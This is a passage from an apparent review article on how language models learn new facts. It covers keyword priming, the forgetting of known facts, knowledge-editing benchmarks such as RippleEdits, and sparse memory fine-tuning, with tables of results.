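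Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in its place in the new text. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more likely ones caused very little. The pattern held in three model families (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama). It appeared after only three presentations of a text, with 20 batches between them.

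The size of the first step can't explain this threshold, because the error on the keyword is one minus its probability, which is almost the same for a probability of 0.001 (0.999) as for 0.00001 (0.99999). But raising the probability to one half takes a larger total change for a less likely keyword, 11.5 in log-odds from 0.00001 compared with 6.9 from 0.001. This would suggest that priming rises with how well the model has memorised the text. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues say they still don't understand the mechanism.

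They tested two remedies. One rewrites the text so that related words lead up to the surprising keyword, for example by describing a banana as "a bright red-orange color" before calling it vermilion. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama.

The other remedy discards the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. In PaLM 2, it reduced priming by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results in the other two model families were similar. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident and don't know why it works. It is puzzling because keeping only the largest changes usually preserves what a model has learned.

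### Which old facts are at risk

Learning new facts can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. Accuracy stayed stable when training included only known facts.

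To find out which new facts interfere with old ones, researchers taught a language model made-up places and the countries they belong to. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with assembled names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points. Learning facts about places with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points, at any scale from a thousand to a million facts.

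Mixing the two kinds of name gave intermediate results. The table shows how similar the model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities were before training, and how much accuracy the model lost after learning 10,000 facts.

| New names | Cosine similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
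| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a linear memory, in which each subject has a vector called a key. To first order, learning a fact about one subject changes the logits for another in proportion to the inner product of their keys. This inner product is the kernel of a linear model with the keys as features. In their formula, forgetting after many new facts grows with the sum of the squared inner products.

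The formula predicts the order of the four rows but does less well when comparing sets of different sizes. With the cosines in the table, a million identifiers have a total squared overlap of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places have at most 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused less. A component common to all the representations might inflate the cosines without causing confusion between facts. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative.

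Self-distillation reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. This method penalises changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy of the model. The penalty applied only to the training examples, but it also protected old facts outside that set. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well.

Similar wording can also spread the damage. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies. When all the training facts of one type, such as people's university subjects, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half, and it also did worse on other types. Errors spread between tasks mainly when the questions shared words, whether or not they were similar in meaning. Adding a few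 known facts late in training greatly reduced the damage.

### What an edit should and should not change

Researchers in knowledge editing try to change a single fact in a model, often by adjusting a small part of its weights. They test each edit against two competing requirements: it should carry over to other wordings of the question and to the fact's consequences, but leave unrelated facts unchanged.

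*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses "generality" for an edit carrying over to rephrased questions and "locality" for it leaving unrelated answers unchanged. For example, after an edit that makes Claudia Sheinbaum the leader of Mexico, the model should also name her when someone asks "Who currently leads Mexico?" Under the paper's locality test, as under zero forgetting, any change from the original model's answer to an unrelated question is a failure, even if the new answer is better. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) instead compares the answers with ones supplied in the data set.

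*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit in more detail. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the benchmark's criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then name that sibling when asked about "Prince Roger Nelson" or the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is also Prince. If asked what Prince's sibling does for a living, it should give the new sibling's profession. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

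Similarity of wording is a poor guide to which answers an edit should change. If an edit changes the model's answer for "sibling of Prince", the answer for "sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records" should change too, because Prince founded the label. The answer for "mother of Prince" should stay the same, although its wording is much closer to the edited phrase. A rule that protects all inputs beyond some distance in wording would therefore protect the wrong ones.

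*SUIT* (2025) reports results on both demands for 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects, made with three methods that edit weights directly. The scores are accuracies from 0 to 1.

| Test | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Should follow the edit** | | | |
| Other names for the subject | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
| Logical consequences | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.188 |
| Facts about the new answer | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.256 |
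| Indirect descriptions of the subject | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Should stay the same** | | | |
| Other valid answers to the same question | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 |
| Other facts about the subject | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.220 |

Every edit made with AlphaEdit and SUIT carried over to other names for the subject, but none carried over to indirect descriptions such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". The edited models also got 40% to 50% of the questions about the subject's other facts wrong. The edits therefore spread too little to indirect descriptions and too much to other facts, so simply making them more or less local would not fix both problems.

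*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports newer results on the same benchmark, RippleEdits. Diffusion models, which don't have to write text from left to right, scored 0.51 to 0.73 on other facts about the subject, while ordinary models scored 0.41 to 0.65. However, RippleEdits scores only the edits that succeeded, so each figure covers a different set of 18 to 99 edits.

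How far an update spreads also depends on how the training data presents the new fact. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), models that learned new facts through background stories reasoned with them better than models trained on the same facts in isolation.

All these tests require someone to decide which facts should change. The RippleEdits paper says that it is unclear how to do this automatically, and that its benchmark doesn't check facts only distantly related to an edit. Even in the Prince example, if the model already associates the new sibling with a different mother, the edit doesn't determine whether the model should change one of the two mothers or treat the pair as half-siblings.

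### Updating only selected memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limited the spread through the model's design. Their 1.3-billion-weight model has a memory layer in place of one of the ordinary layers. The memory holds a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer finds the keys that best match its input and returns a weighted average of their values. It does four separate lookups per token and reads 32 slots in each.

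Updating every slot that a new text reads still causes forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words characteristic of a document:

score = (slot's share of the reads in this batch) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of batches in a background sample of general text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that read the slot. A slot that takes 1% of the current reads scores 0.069 if no background batch reads it and 0 if all of them do. The update changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots, and the keys and the rest of the model stay frozen.

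In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, updating 500 slots at each step. Lin and colleagues compared this sparse memory fine-tuning with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and with LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to the existing layers. The model learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. On NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning.

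The memory method used plain gradient descent, while the other methods used AdamW, a version of Adam. When the other methods also used plain gradient descent, they forgot less but learned less. LoRA's best score on the new facts was then 0.58, with a NaturalQuestions score of 0.09, down from about 0.14. The memory method scored above 0.7 on the new facts. Lin and colleagues also report that the memory method still forgot less when every method used AdamW.

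This design makes the model more like a lookup table, which has exactly zero forgetting. The keys and the other layers are frozen, so a text always reads the same slots unless an update changes one of those slots. If none of the text's tokens reads an updated slot, the model's predictions for that text stay exactly the same after any number of training steps. Training on one text still affects other texts that read the slots it updates, just as inputs that share tiles affect each other in tile coding.

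This sharing also lets a fact carry over to new wordings. Lin and colleagues found that a question and all the training paraphrases of its answer typically shared about 100 to 500 slots. In three examples, updating 25 to 100 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

Their tests measured some generalisation, because the model trained on statements and then answered questions about them. In another test, it trained on rewritten Wikipedia passages and answered questions about their content. But each fact came in many paraphrases, and the tests did not check whether the model could draw consequences from the new facts or do better on questions about facts it had not trained on.

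*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) came closer to testing this. Gupta, Shah and colleagues added memory layers to a 0.5-billion-weight model, trained it on 60,000 medical exam questions and tested it on 1,000 others. They measured forgetting with trivia questions and perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text.

| Method | Medical accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Perplexity |
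|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| Sparse memory, KL | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The KL version uses KL divergence to choose slots by how much more often the model reads them for the batch than for general text. It forgot almost nothing, but its gain on new medical questions was less than half that of full fine-tuning. With Lin and colleagues' TF-IDF rule, the model barely improved. When the model also learned how strongly to weight the memory, the KL version's medical accuracy rose to 37.8%, but its trivia accuracy fell to 22.3%.

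The choice of slots may not explain all of this. Gupta and colleagues first trained the new memory layers on general conversations and did not separate the effects of that stage from those of the sparse updates. In an earlier study by the same group, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues found that the better slot rule depended on the task. TF-IDF preserved more old knowledge when the model learned from one set of trivia questions, and KL preserved more when it learned from another.
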